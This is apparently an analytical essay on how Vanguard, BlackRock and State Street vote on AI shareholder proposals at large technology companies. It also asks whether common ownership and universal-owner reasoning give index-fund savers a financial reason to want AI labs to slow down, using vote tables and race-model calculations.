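Parekh compares the fast route to force-feeding geese, because index funds have to buy the shares even if they think the price is too high. They also can't refuse shares that carry almost no voting influence, though the founders might offer better terms if enough investors did. Index-fund managers can still lobby the index provider, and S&P's consultation was an opportunity to do that.

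### What a listing adds

Listing has already made Anthropic easier to scrutinise. In its filings, the company sets out who controls the board, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and describes conflicts of interest with the cloud companies that are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. It also discloses about $900 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Investors who had only indirect stakes can use this information when they question Amazon or Alphabet. As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to publish proxy statements and voting results.

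Anthropic's spending commitments also support the worry that listed labs will put growth first. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. That is 60% of the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales. To pay the rest of its commitments, it will need rapidly growing revenue, more borrowing or further share sales. Shareholders can't vote the founders out for moving slowly, but a fall in the share price would make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares and would reduce the value of employees' shares.

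Much of this pressure existed before the listing, since Anthropic had already signed the contracts and its private investors wanted a return. The listing makes the pressure visible every trading day. The three managers mostly gain information. They can ask Anthropic's executives better questions than they could a year ago, but they don't have the votes to change the answers while the founders stay united.

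## How have the three managers voted on AI?

Vanguard and BlackRock have opposed nearly all the AI proposals at the big technology companies, and State Street has probably opposed most of them. But none of the proposals that reached a vote asked a company to develop AI more slowly or to guard against a catastrophe. They concerned AI's training data, its electricity use, its use by governments against people, and its political bias.

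### What shareholders asked for

According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The table lists ten results for 2026, taken from Glass Lewis and from *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026), a study for the consultancy Alliance Advisors. These results also average 7.6%, so they are very probably the full set behind Glass Lewis's average.

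| Request, 2026 | Filer | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company will meet its climate targets despite AI's energy use | As You Sow and allies | 18.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Risks of using outside data improperly in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| AI-generated misinformation | Left-leaning investors | | 9.3% | |
| Surveillance and censorship | Left-leaning investors | | 6% | |
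| AI risks in the audit committee's charter | SHARE and others | | 3.7% | |
| Water management | Inspire Investing | | 1.5% | |
| An AI advisory council focused on workers | Not reported | 0.001% | | |

The founders' votes push down the figures for Alphabet and Meta, so those columns understate what other shareholders think.

The drop from 2025 to 2026 doesn't mean that investors turned against the same requests. Support for the data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. The climate proposals averaged 10.9%, up from 10.5%. Less popular requests pulled the overall average down, including the two that would have changed how a company oversees AI. Amazon's advisory council got almost nothing, probably because its sponsor raised it at the meeting itself, after nearly everybody had voted. (Westcott mentions one such proposal from the floor at Amazon.)

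The bigger drop, from 2024 to 2025, came while support for environmental and social proposals was falling across the market. By Stewart's figures, that support fell by about a quarter at large and mid-sized US companies, from 15.2% to 11.6%. Support for AI proposals at the three companies fell by more than half, so the mix of proposals may have mattered here too.

The climate proposals come closest to slowing AI, though their filers had a different aim. As You Sow, a non-profit, filed them with the fund manager Trillium and two religious investors (Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*). As You Sow's Kelly Poole told Raimonde that the companies should commit to powering their data centres without any new fossil fuel plants. A company that kept that promise might have to build more slowly if it couldn't find enough clean power. But the proposals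 asked only for a report, and all three companies replied that they already disclosed enough.

The data proposals, which come from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, have the broadest appeal. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the best-known adviser on shareholder votes, backed them at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. At Alphabet, it opposed left-leaning investors' proposals on misinformation, surveillance and board oversight.

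Microsoft holds its annual meeting in December, so Glass Lewis's averages leave it out. Microsoft's results for 2025 cover a similar range of subjects.

| Request, Microsoft, December 2025 | For | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in countries with serious human rights problems | 1,407m | 3,713m | 27.48% |
| Human rights due diligence | 1,337m | 3,738m | 26.34% |
| AI data usage | 684m | 4,436m | 13.36% |
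| AI tools for oil and gas production | 448m | 4,671m | 8.75% |
| Censorship through a European security programme | 40m | 5,103m | 0.79% |
| Religious and political bias in generative AI | 36m | 5,104m | 0.69% |

The request with the most support came from an individual, Olga Bell Greenbaum D'Angelo. It asked for a report on the implications of putting cloud data centres in places such as Saudi Arabia, where Microsoft had finished building one in December 2024. Microsoft answered that it already carries out human rights assessments and that it withholds certain technologies, such as facial recognition, in some countries. Fifty-nine shareholders with over $80 million in shares filed the due diligence proposal, according to their campaign document, *Risky Business* (2025). GeekWire noted that both votes followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology.

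The two requests about bias and censorship came from conservatives, and hardly any shareholders voted for either. The National Center for Public Policy Research (2025) asked Microsoft to assess whether its programme to help European governments fight cyberattacks could end up suppressing legitimate speech. The American Conservative Values ETF asked how the company oversees the risk that its AI discriminates against religious or political views.

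No proposal in the two tables mentions humans losing control of AI or asks for slower development. Neither subject is among the 2024 and 2025 topics that Glass Lewis lists, which include deepfakes, discrimination by generative AI and the human rights effects of AI advertising. Glass Lewis names no AI proposal at Nvidia. Amazon left seven of 13 proposals off its 2026 ballot, including one on "responsible AI" that might have come closer to these subjects. SOC Investment Group defended that proposal and called for protest votes against the directors it held responsible, but they still got 90% to 94% support.

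A request about the use of AI can win over most outside shareholders, as one did in 2026 at Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to armies and immigration agencies. A religious order asked the company for a human rights impact assessment. The order's Susan Francois, quoted by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, said that 56% of investors other than insiders voted in favour, though this is the filers' own figure. Support for Microsoft's due diligence proposal was about 26% on the same basis. Excluding insiders barely changes Microsoft's result because its directors and executives own only about 2.3 million shares. Palantir's customers may have made the risk more obvious. We can't tell from the 56% figure how the three managers voted, since all of them could have been among the other 44%.

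### How each manager voted

US funds have to report every vote to the SEC on Form N-PX, which is due by the end of August and covers the 12 months to June. The managers also publish their votes in their own databases. Summaries of these records by law firms and researchers mostly give averages for broad groups of proposals, not votes on particular AI proposals. But combined with the companies' vote counts, the averages leave little doubt about how Vanguard and BlackRock voted.

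Vanguard supported no environmental or social proposals in the US in the previous two voting seasons, according to *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Cooley. Westcott classes AI proposals about data, climate and surveillance as environmental or social. BlackRock supported fewer than 2% of environmental and social proposals worldwide in the year to June 2025. It backed 2 of 129 climate proposals in the 2025 season, according to the campaign group Follow This.

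Microsoft's vote counts allow a check of these averages on particular proposals. At the end of 2025 Vanguard held 718 million Microsoft shares, BlackRock 601 million and State Street 306 million. Only 36 million shares backed the report on political bias and 40 million the one on censorship, so none of the three can have voted its whole block for either. The oil and gas proposal got 448 million votes, fewer than Vanguard held and fewer than the roughly 540 million BlackRock could vote. The AI data proposal got 684 million, also fewer than Vanguard held. If BlackRock had supported it, only about 140 million votes would have come from all other shareholders. Too few shares abstained on these proposals for Vanguard or BlackRock to have abstained with its whole block.

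The vote counts don't rule out that BlackRock voted for one of the human rights proposals, because each got more than 1.3 billion votes. The evidence that it didn't is its record of supporting fewer than one in 50 social or environmental proposals.

The same check works for SHARE's proposal on Alphabet's audit committee. The 3.7% support it received amounts to about 457 million votes if turnout matched that on the equal-voting proposal at the same meeting. Vanguard had 529 million votes, so it can't have cast them all in favour. BlackRock had 442 million and almost certainly opposed the proposal too, since its support would have left only about 15 million votes in favour from everyone else, including the filers and their allies.

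| Manager | Environmental and social proposals backed | Dissident board nominees backed, 2025 | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | None in the US in two seasons | 8.6% | Against, almost certainly all |
| BlackRock | Under 2% worldwide, year to June 2025 | 14% | Against, almost certainly nearly all |
| State Street | No separate figure | 11% | Probably against most |

State Street's votes are the hardest to determine. Its 306 million Microsoft shares are fewer than the votes cast for each of four of the six proposals, so it could have supported any of those four. Stewart's average for the three managers, who supported 7.5% of all shareholder proposals in 2025, doesn't separate out State Street. It also includes governance proposals, which investors tend to favor more.

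Other investors supported a far larger share of the same kinds of proposal. The 40 US fund managers outside Stewart's ten largest backed 28.8% of shareholder proposals in 2025, and eight European managers backed 46.7%. Support has also fallen in both groups, but from a much higher level. The European managers backed 60.3% in 2023, when the three index managers already backed less than 10%.

### The reasons they give

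BlackRock supported about 11% of 857 shareholder proposals on all subjects in 2024. Explaining its general approach in its report on that year, it said that most of the environmental and social proposals "were over-reaching, lacked economic merit" or were unlikely to help long-term shareholder value (quoted in Morrison, 2025, *BlackRock Releases Investment Stewardship Report*). It later added that companies were already managing many of the risks in question.

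BlackRock's explanation has some merit. A request to explain climate targets at Meta might take little effort to meet, but the filers of some AI proposals had political aims that most investors don't share, and the companies could point to pages of existing disclosure. But the same explanation covers almost every proposal, and a manager that rejects more than 98% of requests in a category gives filers little idea of what a better-written one would achieve.

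BlackRock and Vanguard put more weight on financial effects in their 2026 guidelines. BlackRock's main stewardship team asks whether a proposal addresses a material risk to a company's long-term financial performance, and rejects proposals that try to micromanage the company. Cooley's summary of the changes mentions no new rule on AI at either firm.

A proposal about AI safety could pass BlackRock's test if it concerned, for example, how the board would handle a dangerous failure that exposed the company to huge lawsuits. A request to delay a particular model would almost certainly count as micromanagement. Harm to people outside the company that cost its shareholders nothing would be hard to fit into either manager's policy.

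BlackRock's 2026 guidelines allow it to support a relevant proposal, or use its votes on directors, when a board poorly oversees material risks involving employees, customers, regulators or communities. AI risks could plausibly qualify. The guidelines allow this only where BlackRock thinks the board is failing shareholders' long-term financial interests.

BlackRock and Vanguard now each have two stewardship teams with separate policies. BlackRock's main team covers about 90% of its assets, according to Cooley, and the other works with its stock-pickers. Vanguard's split may change little for now, because its two teams' policies for US companies are identical apart from the funds they cover.

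The managers may also raise AI with companies privately. All three had published stewardship reports for 2025 by May 2026 (Romanek 2026, *The “Big 3” Institutional Investors Publish Their 2025 Stewardship Reports*). Such reports usually count meetings and describe selected cases. They can show that AI came up in a conversation, but they are weak evidence of how hard the manager pushed, because the manager writes them. BlackRock also states in its guidelines that it doesn't engage with companies to influence control of them, which reflects SEC guidance from February 2025.

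### Votes on directors

A manager that dislikes shareholder proposals could still express concern about AI by voting against directors. Neither Vanguard nor BlackRock did so with its whole block at Microsoft in December 2025. Hugh Johnston drew the most opposition of any director, with 438 million votes against, well below the number of shares either manager could vote. Neither manager voted its whole block against executive pay either, which drew 416 million votes against. The totals don't rule out that State Street opposed Johnston or the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who drew 337 million votes against.

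The three managers have sided with company boards more often in recent years. By Stewart's figures, they voted against, or withheld support from, 4% of management proposals in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025. Most of these votes are on directors, so the managers have been using their main binding power less.

They are also reluctant to replace directors when activist investors propose alternatives. In 2025 Vanguard supported 8.6% of the candidates whom activists put forward against the boards of US companies, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025), which takes these figures from the data provider Diligent, reports that only one campaign that year had the support of all three. Most of these contests are about money, and many challengers deserve to lose. But an activist who wanted to put AI safety experts on a board would still face managers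 that rarely support challengers, even though all three backed new directors at the oil company Exxon in 2021.

### Could the managers have changed the results at Microsoft?

When a Microsoft shareholder switches from "against" to "for", the gap between the two sides closes by two votes for each share, so the number of shares that must switch is

(votes against − votes for) ÷ 2

For the proposal on data centres and human rights, this is (3,713 − 1,407) ÷ 2, or 1,153 million shares. For the AI data proposal, it is (4,436 − 684) ÷ 2, or 1,876 million. The table shows what would have happened if different combinations of the managers had switched their votes.

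| Managers switching | Shares | Data centres and human rights (needs 1,153m) | AI data usage (needs 1,876m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock and State Street | 907m | Fails | Fails |
| Vanguard and State Street | 1,024m | Fails | Fails |
| Vanguard and BlackRock | 1,319m | Passes | Fails |
| All three | 1,625m | Passes with 59% | Fails with 45% |

The human rights proposal would have passed only if both Vanguard and BlackRock had supported it. Even excluding the tenth of BlackRock's shares that it probably can't vote, the two managers together would have had 106 million more shares than the proposal needed.

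The AI data proposal would have failed even if all three managers had supported it. It would still have needed votes from about 251 million more shares, over 3% of Microsoft. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the company's larger shareholders, would have supplied only about 100 million.

The results in the table assume that all three managers voted every share against both proposals, which is likely for Vanguard and less certain for State Street. If a manager voted in favour, its shares are already in the "for" column and can't be added again. The calculation also uses holdings from around the end of 2025, although Microsoft based the right to vote on who held shares on 30 September. It ignores clients who chose their own voting policy and any shares out on loan.

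The number of other investors who support a proposal matters just as much. A nearly identical request about AI data won 36.19% support at Microsoft in December 2024, according to PRI's *MICROSOFT CORPORATION* page. At 2025 turnout, that level of support would have been about 707 million shares short of a majority. Vanguard's stake was probably between the 665 million shares in its February 2024 filing and the 718 million it held at the end of 2025. Vanguard backed no US social proposals that season, so it came close to deciding the outcome alone.

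Support then fell by 23 percentage points in a year, or about 1.17 billion votes. Vanguard can't have caused this, since it was already opposed. BlackRock and State Street held about 907 million shares between them, so even if both changed sides, other large holders must have too. ISS may have contributed, because it supported 10% of environmental and social proposals in 2025, down from 43% in 2024, by Westcott's count.

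### An index-like owner that announces its votes

Like an index fund, Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, but it is far more open about its votes. It publishes them five days before a meeting where it can and explains every vote against a board, according to *Our voting* (2025) by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund for the Norwegian state. The fund did this while voting at 7,936 meetings in the first half of 2025, so owning so many companies doesn't make early disclosure impractical.

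At Microsoft in 2025, the fund voted for the proposal on data centres and human rights and against the other five. It also opposed the executive pay package and Nadella's re-election, the latter because it objects to one person being both chairman and chief executive. Other shareholders could see these votes five days before the meeting. Two news reports from the same day described them accurately but differently. Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that the fund would defy Microsoft's board over human rights. *Norway* (Skjeseth, 2025), a Bloomberg report, presented the fund as backing Microsoft on human rights because it had rejected the due diligence proposal.

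The fund owned 1.35% of Microsoft, which gave it about 100 million votes. The proposal it supported received 70 million more votes than the due diligence proposal it opposed, so its own votes can account for the difference. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether its announcement persuaded anyone else.

The fund gave the same standard reason for rejecting each of the five proposals it opposed, on topics from political censorship to AI data. It said Microsoft did not seem to have significant gaps in how it managed or reported the risk. That doesn't explain why the fund was satisfied with Microsoft's human rights checks after the company's own review had missed the Israeli military's use of its cloud.

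The managers' opposition to AI proposals isn't proof of indifference, since Norges Bank Investment Management, which regularly opposes boards, also rejected most of what was on Microsoft's ballot. That included the data proposal, which it had opposed the year before. But it distinguishes between companies and requests. Its *Vår stemmegivning* page shows that in June 2026 it supported a proposal for an outside assessment of Palantir's human rights due diligence, six months after rejecting a due diligence report at Microsoft. Vanguard's record shows no such distinctions because it supported none of the proposals.

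Microsoft's shareholders will vote on due diligence again on 8 December 2026. If everyone else voted as they did in 2025, holders of 1.2 billion shares would have to switch for the proposal to pass. Vanguard's larger stewardship team and BlackRock had 1.153 billion at the end of 2025, so State Street or Vanguard's smaller team would also have to switch. The Form N-PX filings that cover the meeting are not due until the end of August 2027, though the managers' own databases may show their votes sooner.

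## Why might an owner of every AI company want them to slow down?

An investor who owns shares in every AI company gains little when one beats another to a new model, because part of the winner's profit comes out of the loser's. But they would lose heavily if the race ended in a disaster that damaged the whole economy. Savers in index funds may therefore have a financial reason to want slower or safer development, even though the managers who vote their shares have opposed nearly every shareholder proposal on AI. This reason is strong if AI companies are mostly racing to take profits from each other, but weak if savers would lose a lot by getting AI later.

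### How shared owners could change a company's aims

Common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, complicates economists' usual assumption that a company maximises its own profit. If most of a company's owners also own its rival, they don't want it to earn an extra dollar by costing the rival two.

The economist Julio Rotemberg turned this idea into a theory in 1984, and Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed the version that later researchers have used. In this version, company *i* tries to maximise

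own profit + *w* × (profit of rival *j*), with one such term for each rival

The profit weight *w* is how much company *i* values a dollar of rival *j*'s profit relative to a dollar of its own. At 0 the companies compete normally, and at 1 they behave as if they had merged.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson derive the weight from two assumptions in *Common Ownership in America*, a study of S&P 500 companies from 1980 to 2017. The first is that shareholders care about the total profit from everything they own. The second is that a company serves all its shareholders' interests at once but gives more weight to those with more control over it. Together these give

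*w* = Σ (control in *i* × stake in *j*) ÷ Σ (control in *i* × stake in *i*)

where Σ means adding up over all the shareholders.

Suppose three index-fund managers hold 9%, 8% and 4% of each of two rival AI companies. A founder holds 13% of the first company and none of the second. Everyone else's holding is small enough to ignore, because a million shareholders with a millionth of the company each would add only 0.000001 to either sum.

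If each shareholder's control equals its stake, the numerator for the founder's company is 0.09² + 0.08² + 0.04², or 0.0161. The denominator adds the founder's 0.13², for a total of 0.0330. The weight on the rival's profit is therefore 0.0161 ÷ 0.0330, or about 0.49, so the company would give up a dollar of its own profit to spare its rival a loss of a little over two dollars.

If the founder instead holds 60.8% of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the other 87% of the shares carry only 39.2% of the votes, and each manager's control is about 0.45 times its stake. The numerator falls to 0.0073 and the denominator is 0.0073 + (0.608 × 0.13) = 0.0863, so the weight drops to about 0.08.

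Even 0.08 is probably too high, because a founder with a majority wins every ordinary vote. If we treat the founder's control as complete and everyone else's as zero, the numerator contains only the founder's stake in the rival. The founder has no such stake, so the weight is zero. Backus and colleagues note that when a company has diversified investors, it is hard to justify the usual assumption that it maximises only its own profits, because it would have to ignore all of those investors. But a company whose founder holds a majority can ignore them.

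The rival has no founder, and all its large owners hold the same percentage of both companies. Its weight on the founder's company is therefore 0.0161 ÷ 0.0161, or 1.

| Founder's control of the first company | First company's weight on the second | Second company's weight on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to stake (13%) | 0.49 | 1 |
| 60.8% of the votes | 0.08 | 1 |
| Complete | 0 | 1 |

If companies really behaved this way, the one without a founder would hold back to protect its owners' stake in the founder's company, which would take advantage. Common ownership might then slow Microsoft and Amazon without restraining Meta.

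### How far to trust the weights

Shared ownership has grown. *Common Ownership Around the World* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are now the largest shareholders in nearly 40% of US public companies, up from 3% in 2005. Backus and colleagues calculate how much weight an S&P 500 company would place on another's profits, relative to its own, if it acted in its shareholders' interests. The average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017.

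But they don't believe that companies act on weights this large. Taken literally, the theory implies that by 2017 more than 10% of S&P 500 companies were shifting profits to other companies at the expense of their own undiversified shareholders. They call such predictions unrealistically strong and suspect that the theory is wrong about how owners control companies.

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson know of no model of voting that formally justifies the usual assumption that an investor's control equals its stake. Data on companies' behaviour can't settle the matter either, they explain in a companion paper, because an industry has a handful of companies and several thousand investors. Even someone who knew the profit weights couldn't work out how much control each investor had. O'Brien, who helped develop the framework, also says in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that how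 ownership translates into control is unsettled. The 0.49 is therefore better evidence of what a company's owners would want than of what its executives will do.

A company can also own part of a rival. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic entitles it to about 13 cents of every dollar that Anthropic earns for its shareholders, which gives Alphabet a small reason to mind less if Anthropic gets ahead of Google DeepMind. Unlike the effect of shared owners, this incentive remains when founders control the votes, because the founders' own Alphabet shares also gain from Anthropic's profit.

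### What shared owners could do to a race

Most work on common ownership is about prices, but the same reasoning applies to a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

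A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*.

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *µ*.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *e* × *s*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *ε* × *e* × *s* ÷ *µ*.
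3. The team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces *ε* more risk of disaster. The expected cost is *ε* ÷ *n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or full safety if this is more than 1

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss shareholders, but their model can easily include a weight on rivals' profits. A company that puts weight *w* on a rival's profit gets a payoff of *w* when that rival wins safely, so its enmity is 1 − *w*. The table shows the results for three companies that put the same weight on each other's profits, with *µ* = 1.

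| Profit weight | Safety chosen, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities unknown | Risk of disaster, capabilities known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 67% | 75% |
| 0.08 | 0.36 | 64% | 73% |
| 0.49 | 0.65 | 35% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0% | 37% |

A company that cares less about who wins has less to gain from cutting corners, so it chooses more safety. The percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of *µ*, but the direction of the effect doesn't. In this example, a weight of 0.49 makes a large difference, while the 0.08 that the formula gives for a company like Meta makes almost none.

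The last column is relevant to shareholders who ask for more disclosure. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader can see how close the second team is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when nobody has this information. Reports on how a company manages risks might still help, but making companies publish their progress towards stronger models could make the race more dangerous.

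This argument assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company can do better by arriving second and learning from the leader's mistakes. If so, AI companies have less reason to rush, and their shared owners have less reason to slow them down. They also list conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, including large shared gains if all of them cooperate and large shared losses if they don't. Common ownership creates both conditions for shareholders, but not for executives whose pay and reputation depend on their own company winning.

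### How much slower would a shared owner go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A faster lab has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but it adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share.

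In Gan's main scenario, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. An investor with equal stakes in all three labs would want something close to the common rule, because one of them wins the prize however fast they go.

Gan measures the difference by how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 reflects ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 comes from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

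Gan's paper is not about common ownership, but we can add a profit weight *w* to its model. For three labs, the required reduction becomes

(0.75 + 7.5 × (1 − *w*)) ÷ (1 + 2*w*)

A weight of 0.08 reduces the number of points labs require from 8.3 to 6.6, and a weight of 0.49 reduces it to 2.3. In Gan's scenario, labs that require 2.75 points run a 33% risk of catastrophe. A weight of about a half should therefore reduce the risk from 75% to below 33%, even though the labs would still be competing.

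Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by a group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, and uses it as an illustration. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing lab requires only 1.7 points, and the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The model leaves out the labs' revenue during the period, which makes delay look less expensive than it would be for their owners, but it also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, including the other companies in an index fund.

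Little research applies common ownership to AI, and there seems to be no published study that calculates profit weights for AI labs. The closest work is about other ways of sharing the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for example, extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model to include a promise by the winner to share an extremely large profit. Common ownership resembles such a promise, except that only shareholders benefit.

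### The universal owner's sum

A universal owner is an investor with such diversified holdings that when one company harms others, the investor's own portfolio loses value. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea around 2000, and law professors including Madison Condon and Jeffrey Gordon have since applied it to climate change. A diversified fund avoids most risks that affect only one company, but it can't diversify away a risk to the whole market. Gordon calls stewardship aimed at such risks "systematic stewardship".

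*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) describes an example from Condon. Suppose BlackRock could force Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, at a cost of 20% of their share price. BlackRock's clients would lose $6.3 billion on the two oil companies, but their share of the avoided climate damage would be worth $9.7 billion today, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. An investor who owned only Exxon would only lose money.

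The same kind of sum works for AI. Slowing down pays if

(cut in the risk of disaster) × (share of the portfolio lost in a disaster) > (share of the portfolio lost by slowing)

Suppose AI companies make up 30% of an index-fund saver's portfolio, and slowing down would lower their value by 5%. The portfolio would lose 1.5%. If a disaster would wipe out half of the portfolio, slowing down is worthwhile for the saver if it cuts the risk of disaster by more than 1.5 ÷ 50, or 3 percentage points. A founder whose whole fortune is in AI companies would lose 5% by slowing down. If a disaster would halve that fortune too, the risk would have to fall by more than 10 points. A slowdown that cut the risk by 5 points would therefore be good for the saver and bad for the founder.

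Whether 3 points is a lot depends on the size of the risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. To be worthwhile, slowing down has to remove more than half of a 5% risk but only about an eighth of a 25% risk. No fund manager can measure such probabilities to within a few points, so two managers who accept the argument could reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

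### What the same owner gains from fast AI

The 1.5% cost estimate is probably too low. The ten largest stocks rose from about 19% of the S&P 500 in 2015 to nearly 41% in 2025, according to ProMarket's *Your 401k Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* (2026). Not all ten are AI companies, but ProMarket describes the index as extraordinarily concentrated in AI. The ten accounted for only 32% of the index's earnings, so their prices depend heavily on future growth, and a slowdown could easily lower those prices by more than 5%.

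Condon's example works partly because Exxon and Chevron are a small part of BlackRock's holdings. BlackRock's stake in Nvidia alone was worth about $336 billion in early 2026. If a slowdown reduced Nvidia's share price by 20%, BlackRock's clients would lose about $67 billion, more than ten times their loss on the two oil companies in Condon's example.

Nvidia also complicates the theory of common ownership. It is mainly a supplier to the other AI companies, and shared ownership of a supplier and its customers is a reason to build more, whereas shared ownership of rivals is a reason to slow down. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, shows that shared owners give a company a reason to value its suppliers' profits as well as its rivals'. If we count only the three managers' stakes, Microsoft's weight on Nvidia's profit is about 0.97. Suppose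 Microsoft pays $30,000 for a chip, and half of that is profit for Nvidia. For an investor with equal stakes in both companies, that half moves from one to the other, so the chip effectively costs $15,000. Such an investor would want Microsoft to buy more chips than it would choose to for its own benefit.

Most of the other companies in the index hope to gain from AI too, partly by spending less on wages. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues studied mergers between investment firms, which gave companies new shared owners. Where the companies hired from the same local labour market, they became more likely to patent ways of automating work, and their employment grew more slowly. Emmens and colleagues suggest this is because a company that hires more people pushes up wages for its neighbours, which shared owners would rather avoid. So shared owners may want more automation, even if they also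 want less of a race between AI labs.

Such gains can change the break-even calculation. If slowing AI also cost the other 70% of the portfolio 2% of its value, the total cost would be 2.9%, and the risk would have to fall by 5.8 points instead of 3. A saver with $50,000 in an index fund and a salary of $60,000 might still prefer a slowdown, because losing the job would cost more than any likely gain on the fund. But the salary isn't part of the portfolio, so a manager who maximises the fund's value has no reason to count it.

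Investors' desire for returns can also work directly against safety. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warned that investments from Microsoft and Google might lead OpenAI and Anthropic to put less weight on safety, which both companies had said they wanted to prioritise.

### Harms that fall outside the portfolio

Tallarita accepts that diversified investors probably have more reason than undiversified ones to reduce climate risk, but he objects that a portfolio covers only part of society. Index funds own large companies, not small farms or family businesses, and they don't bear consumers' losses, so a measure that protects large companies and hurts everyone else would benefit an index fund.

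The same gap exists for AI. If a company's systems help a government spy on its citizens or flood an election with false information, the victims bear most of the harm, and the share price may not move. A disaster that shut down factories and payment systems in rich countries would hurt savers' portfolios, but the most a portfolio can lose is 100%, whether the disaster causes a deep depression or kills everyone. The universal-owner argument therefore gives too little weight to the worst outcomes. A slowdown that cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point would fail the break-even test if it cost 1.5% of the portfolio's value, though few people would think it a bad choice.

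Harm to people in much of the world would also have little effect on BlackRock's portfolios. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people, but Tallarita finds that they provide only 8% of the revenues behind the firm's 30 largest exchange-traded funds.

Tallarita also argues that investors care too little about the distant future. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the world economy and could produce $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which is within the range he says experts recommend for climate damage, it should be willing to spend $809 million in 2023. At the stock market's 7%, it would spend no more than $2 million. This objection is weaker for AI if the danger is close. At a 7% discount rate, a 50% loss in ten years counts as a 25% loss today, which raises the break-even from 3 points to about 6.

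Common owners could also get the slowdown they want without any gain in safety. If AI companies competed less, they might simply charge customers more and improve their products less often, which would raise their joint profits.

Investors in index funds don't all have the same interests. The three managers run many different funds, and a slowdown that helped the whole market could hurt people who had chosen a technology fund. In *Fiduciary Deadlock* (2023), Tallarita argues that sacrificing one company for the rest of the portfolio creates a conflict between the duties that managers and directors owe to different people. Pressing several companies to slow down at once would also raise antitrust questions. The managers would gain little, since they earn only a small fee on whatever they save for their clients.

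### Rivals that would keep racing

The calculations so far assume that all the important labs slow down. Backus and colleagues find that a single competitor with no shared owners, which they call a "maverick", greatly weakens the effect of common ownership on prices, because it has no reason to hold back. Several AI companies could have the same effect. Zuckerberg can ignore Meta's index-fund shareholders, and the people who control OpenAI and Anthropic can ignore index-fund managers too. The managers have even less influence over Chinese labs.

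Tallarita found the same obstacle among the 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global share index. About two-thirds of their combined value was in companies where insiders held more than 5% of the shares, a stake he considers large enough to frustrate outside investors.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much one lab could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, the rivals might speed up instead.

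A universal owner would mind less than a founder if one company slowed down alone. If Microsoft held back and lost customers to Amazon, savers who owned both would recover some of the loss through their Amazon shares. They would recover much less if the customers went to a Chinese lab.

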